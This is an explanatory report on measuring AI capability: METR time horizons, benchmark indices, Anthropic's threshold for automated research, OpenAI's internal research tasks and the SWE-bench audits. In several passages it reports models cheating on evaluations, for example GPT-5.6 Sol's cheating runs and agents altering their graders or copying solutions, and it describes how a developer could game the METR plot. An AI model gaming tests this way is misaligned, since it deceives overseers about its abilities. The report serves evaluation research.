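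METR's published confidence intervals are wide, and its larger task suite did not narrow them in relative terms. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, quotes a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 95% confidence interval on the older suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was about 11 times the lower. For Claude Opus 4.6, which followed about two and a half months later, METR estimated about 12 hours on the larger suite, version 1.1. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of about 12.

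METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the Opus 4.6 estimate, which he recalled as about 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

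Cotra, who works at METR, still changed her forecasts. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. This was a reasonable use of a noisy measurement. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the new result was evidence of progress, even if the amount of progress was unclear. The result was poor evidence for a limit, because an interval reaching 66 hours can't show that the model would fail at a week's work.

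### Two results without a usable upper limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart. It gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours" and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. A true horizon of 17 hours or 100 hours would fit that statement, but some readers took it as a measurement of 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, called the result "a new autonomy record" and described tasks of "roughly 16 hours", though it repeated METR's warning about noise. The result means that the rule-out argument can no longer rely on the model having failed the test, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how dangerous the model is.

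In June, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Suppose a model attempts five 20-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its estimated time horizon depends on how evaluators score the two runs in which it cheated. If they count those runs as failures, the model has solved two of five tasks, and the implied horizon is 13 hours. If they exclude them, it has solved two of three, and the horizon is 40 hours. If they count them as successes, it has solved four of five, and the horizon is 80 hours.

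Each of these ways of scoring a cheating run can bias the result. Counting the run as a failure correctly records that the model didn't do the task as intended, but the model may have been able to do it and found a quicker route to the score. Leaving the run out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this discards failures and inflates the horizon. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it hasn't done. For someone deciding whether to use the model for work, the low figure, which comes from counting cheats as failures, is the prudent one. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability should be wary of that figure, because the model may be more capable than it suggests.

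The chart also omits some models, because METR evaluates them as its staff have time. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, so a model's absence is not evidence about its ability. The May list, for example, had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR has since relied on a wider set of evidence for individual models. In September, METR (2026) summarised its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. It was assessing whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR did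 not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented a new version of the suite, TH2. Some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. On TH2, horizons double every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by about ten in a year, compared with eight at the earlier pace of doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's same-day article on the update.

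Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy for a suite that can no longer put an upper limit on a model's time horizon, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. METR therefore has reason to estimate task lengths instead of measuring them, and Cotra had already noted that the long tasks in the earlier suite more often had estimated times. Including many 100-hour tasks would stop the fitted time horizon from growing without limit, but if the 100 hours is itself an estimate, part of the uncertainty moves from the model's success rate to the task lengths.

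The open-ended tasks address a different weakness. Developers train models for coding and mathematics partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Progress on checkable tasks might therefore run ahead of progress on the rest of a researcher's job.

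Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR judged recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That bar is evidently lower than producing a design the staff would use.

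These results provide information that another hundred coding tasks would not, because they sample a type of work that the older suite left out. They are also much harder to turn into a trend, because a few experts' verdicts on a few designs have no natural scale like hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works on the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

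### How much depends on the human times

The horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted nine days after METR's update, tested how much those times matter. METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis allows for uncertainty in the times when only a few people completed a task, when people failed it, or when METR had to use an estimate.

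Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true horizon behind a 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

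The trend in time horizons holds up better than their level because an error that multiplies every task time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, a recorded rise from four hours to eight should have been a rise from two hours to four, which is still one doubling over the same number of months.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its testers start each task without the knowledge of the code and the people that a professional doing similar work would have. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. But METR averages only successful attempts, which could make the times too short. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the recorded time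 is still four hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

One error could also change the slope. If METR assigned its strongest testers to its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated by more than earlier models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it.

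### What critics dispute and METR concedes

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the suite consists of contrived software problems and that its human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's own peers. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Much of the criticism of the tasks comes from METR's own paper, as Witkin acknowledges. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The model never has to coordinate or compete with another agent. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. These features tend to make the suite easier than ordinary work, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents' performance fell substantially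 when they were scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by an automatic test alone.

The objection about people is weaker against the trend in time horizons than against their level. If the sample were uniformly fast or slow, every horizon would shift by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. A bias that differed between short and long tasks could distort the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

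In an earlier critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's original tasks and finds the technical report mostly responsible, but objects that METR's blog and tweets dropped its qualifications. He also calls the chart's premise flawed, partly because it uses human time to stand for difficulty. One task in the collection, a program to match payments across time zones and currencies, has a recorded human time of 23 hours 37 minutes, but what makes it slow for a person may not make it hard for a model. On tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always solved some and always failed others, which gives Marcus some support. However, human time and success are strongly related overall, which counts against rejecting the measure completely.

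*How to game the METR plot* describes a narrower problem: a developer could raise its models' time horizon without much general progress. When METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and most came from cybersecurity contests in which players break into a practice system. HCAST publishes descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could see which subjects dominate that range and train on them. METR keeps the tasks themselves secret, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but doesn't prevent this kind of training. The developer would be raising the success rate on a type of task that makes up a far larger share of the suite than of real use. The article shows that a developer could do this, but a high horizon is not by itself evidence that any has. Tasks added since then have reduced the weight of those six, but the suite has only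 five tasks of 16 hours or more, so it has the same weakness at the top of its range.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, conceded several of these points in a note that METR (2026) published in January. He wrote that the set of tasks from which METR draws its sample is not well defined, so different reasonable ways of extending that set could give quite different trends. All the tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback. METR has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so the suite provides no basis for choosing between these readings. He called speculation about the effects of such long horizons "fraught".

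Kwa nonetheless defends the main result, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, reports that one of the paper's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand the criticism. The evidence is strongest for steady exponential growth on the kinds of task METR samples. Through March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Kwa also sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no finite horizon.

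The growth rate on METR's suite carries over to real work if a model's horizon on messy work stays a constant fraction of its horizon on the suite. If that fraction were always one tenth, and both horizons doubled every four months, messy work would lag by a little over three doublings, or about 13 months. The level on METR's chart would be too high for real work, but the growth rate would be right. If the fraction is shrinking, the lag lengthens and the growth rate is too high as well.

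METR has evidence for something like the steady gap. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels in other domains, and it expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's judgement tasks are more directly relevant to the dispute than its coding tasks, but they have not yet produced a growth rate to compare.

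## Benchmark indices and the speed of real AI research

A suite with few hard tasks left can still contribute to an index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a widely used index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, and uses it to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research. One of the thresholds in its safety policy depends on that judgement.

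### How an index joins benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks:

chance of a correct answer = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. The ECI applies the same kind of equation to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

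Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so a fitting program looks for the values that best reproduce the whole table of results. Results from models tested on several benchmarks place those benchmarks on a common scale. If a 2024 model was tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is. The index can then compare a 2023 model tested only on the easy one with a 2026 model tested only on the hard one. A nearly saturated benchmark does little to distinguish strong models, because a model five units above its difficulty scores 99.3% and a model six units above scores 99.8%. The index therefore still needs a supply of hard benchmarks.

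The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models and doesn't correspond to any amount of work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

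### Why scores rise together

Giving each model a single ability score makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. They do on most capability benchmarks, for several possible reasons. More computing power and better training data improve many skills at once. Developers also train for the same popular kinds of task, and benchmarks with the same answer format tend to rank models alike, as Desai and colleagues found. Some of the correlation arises simply because newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills rise together over time, as height and vocabulary do in children.

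The fitted ability combines all of these causes, so a rising index is good evidence that models are improving on the sampled benchmarks, but weaker evidence of a general ability that would carry over to untested work.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Progress on the first three sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. It also warns that the three accelerating measures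 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### The policy threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes and summarises the two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI capability improvement, meaning "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring at the baseline rate.

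Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. To meet the threshold, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

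The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he assumed the code was of equal quality. Others at METR disagreed with his estimate. Even if Kwa is right, capabilities would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

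The AECI provides a more direct estimate. An analyst fits one line to the scores of models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If the earlier rate was 10 points a year (an invented figure) and the later rate is 19, the acceleration is 1.9 times. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ratio, but stretching the upper part of the scale would. The calculation counts a gain from 160 to 161 as much progress as a gain from 130 to 131, and no independent measure of research progress confirms that the two are equal.

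### The estimates of autumn 2026

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were poorly framed. In its August report, Anthropic judged that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

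| Estimate | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's own assessment, 5 November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

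These figures draw on different data, so they do not show that the pace rose from month to month. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. A few models that outsiders cannot test therefore have a large effect on METR's estimate.

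thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or roughly a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. If that test is the better guide to AI research, the index understated the improvement that mattered most for the threshold.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

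METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi quotes METR's list of the material it could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. That range is wider than the statistical interval around 1.9 because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

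METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add together, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without it. METR attributed much less of the acceleration in late 2025 to AI, as other causes probably played a large role then.

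Other explanations remain possible. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump with Mythos might be due to chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI. METR's data count against the compute explanation, and several later models make chance less likely. Catching up is harder to exclude, because a company can copy methods that have worked elsewhere. In an analysis Naam also cites, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

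Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi reports that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on data or computing power for experiments. METR says it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times and it is not confident.

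Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable case for keeping methods secret, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration, which is the most disputed part of the finding.

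METR gives two reasons why the index may overstate the real gain. The benchmarks consist of easily verified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on other work, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the invented example were 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The policy partly guards against a slow baseline by requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier progress. METR also warns that its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

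### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

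In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second a forecast.

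The index could not have settled the question, because an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one, and a trend in scores appears only after the research behind it is finished. Basing the decision on a forecast avoids that delay but makes the decision harder to audit. Anthropic's filing doesn't name the future models or give the acceleration the company expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

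### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has published data closer to real use, showing how often agents complete tasks from its researchers on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success in these figures means completing the task unaided, and OpenAI estimates both the success rate and the human working time. Its September report described the same idea in terms of how often agents needed help. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Completing a task unaided differs from passing a test written in advance, and it doesn't guarantee good work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half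 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference code, which runs finished models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

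Because of these differences, the overall rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, the average would be 52%. If monitoring tasks made up 70% of the total, it would be 63%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rate could also understate the agents' improvement if growing trust led researchers to hand over harder work.

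### Setting the two measures side by side

One can roughly convert OpenAI's figures into time horizons by placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its time range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
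| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it uses.

For February and March, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and three to four hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures are at least 19 times and roughly 14 to 19 times the March values in the table. Part of the gap reflects poor transfer, but the two measures also differ in ways that have nothing to do with it:

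- METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Researchers' requests can be ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools can break.
- METR chose its tasks and keeps them fixed between versions of the suite. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change from month to month.
- METR mostly times people who are new to the code. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a ten-hour METR task could be a one-hour task for a researcher who knows the system.
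- OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, while METR has actual timings for many of its tasks.
- A program usually decides success at METR. OpenAI estimates whether the agent did the job without help.
- Cheating can inflate scores on automatic tests. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.
- METR tests one named model at a time with a standard set-up. OpenAI's figures cover the agents in use in a given month, with the company's own tools and whatever computing budget each researcher chose.
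- A horizon is a point on a fitted curve, whereas OpenAI reports average success within a range of task lengths.
- METR is an outside evaluator, and OpenAI is reporting on its own products.

The difference in human times could explain much of the gap. Dividing a 16-hour horizon by ten gives 1.6 hours, about twice the March value of 51 minutes. But ten is the top of the estimated range, and a smaller correction would leave more of the gap unexplained.

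### Is the gap growing?

Naam estimates the 80% horizon for research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unsolvable requests and tool errors. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

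The choice of 80% seems to affect how much the gap widened. In the table, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold from March to October, equivalent to doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 19 months. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The gap with METR's four-month doubling time therefore widened a little at the 50% level and considerably at the 80% level.

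Faults in the tasks could produce some of this pattern. If 15% of requests fail for reasons outside the agent's control, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon could then stay low for a long time while the agent improved. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. Another weakness of his comparison is that the recent benchmark horizons are projected from an index rather than measured.

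The main reply to Naam is that both series are rising fast. Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and Naam concedes that a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if each took four months. But the reply depends on real work keeping up that pace. If each doubling took 19 months, five would take about eight years. The 20-month estimate is more relevant if researchers check the agents' work and can tolerate frequent failures, and the eight-year estimate is more relevant if the agents work unsupervised.

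### Faster research with unreliable agents

Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast even if its agents fail at most long tasks. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that often fails can still save time if its user spots the failures quickly. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep coding agents for three months. These figures measure how much staff value the agents, which may differ from how much the agents speed up research.

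OpenAI's index shows less sign of a doubling. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and sets of models differ, but it suggests that heavy use of agents need not double the pace of progress, and that Anthropic's result may not hold for other companies.

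In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Princeton researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to do the research on their own. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but they dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and left more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two cases are too few for a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had produced the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But these failures involve choosing and revising a line of research, which a benchmark of well-specified tasks barely tests.

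## Coding benchmarks against code review and working developers

Programmers keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can compare coding benchmarks with real use in several ways. Much of this research concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. After its release in August 2024, companies routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models.

### What one item contains

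Each problem comes from an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review one another's changes. A user describes a fault in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code or reject. The original SWE-bench uses issues that a merged pull request had resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change.

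The model's change succeeds only if it passes every test in a set hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others pass both before and after the original fix, and catch changes that break something else.

Programmers wrote the first kind of test to check one particular fix, so it can reject other good fixes. In one item, a user reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". The test required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model could not read.

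OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such items. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of the original problems, with three checking each one. It excluded any problem to which at least one of the three raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the 500 problems that OpenAI kept. Scores also rose within each difficulty band, which suggests that the screening removed impossible problems, not just hard ones.

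SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample of programming. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of its problems come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% from the five largest of its 12 code repositories. All are in Python, and half date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% are bug fixes, and experienced engineers could complete around 90% in under an hour. Reweighting the results towards new features would mean relying on only about 45 problems, none of them from a company's private code.

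### The link to OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI built the set partly for its Preparedness Framework. In 2024, the ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key component of the framework's Medium risk level for model autonomy, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to track it. The company was concerned that broken items made models look less capable than they were. It also noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. This tenfold range weakens any argument that a model lacks a capability, because users may find a better scaffold than the evaluators did.

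In its revised framework, OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "research category", an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. Coding scores kept a less formal role. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its evaluation results still informed its deployment and safety decisions.

### Two audits in 2026

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as the name of a new function. In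 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that models often fail. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid.

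A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

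This shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much that raised their scores. Since unfair tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, a rise from 75% to 81% could reflect better programming or better recall. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI whose public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track SWE-bench Pro too, partly to ground discussions of AI safety.

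OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. By then, scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

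The top score is hard to reconcile with so many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the agents' review left only 531 tasks without a "broken" label. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these were probably easy to pass because their tests checked too little of what the task required, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

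### What agents' transcripts reveal

A benchmark records the same pass whether the model solved the problem or copied the solution. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should read the logs, the full record of an agent's instructions, actions and output. They read hundreds of logs and gathered other evaluators' examples of scores that were too high or too low.

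Scores were too high when agents found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, looked up later versions of the code they were meant to fix, or altered the program that graded them. They were too low when tools failed, when graders were too strict, or when graders counted a model's refusal as inability. In some evaluations, tool errors caused more than half of the task failures. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the sources of METR's time-horizon tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

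Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used a strict measure that credits a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led this measure to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50%. Strict measures are very sensitive to such faults. If a mistake by the simulated customer ruined one attempt in ten at random, a perfect agent would succeed in all five only 59% of the time.

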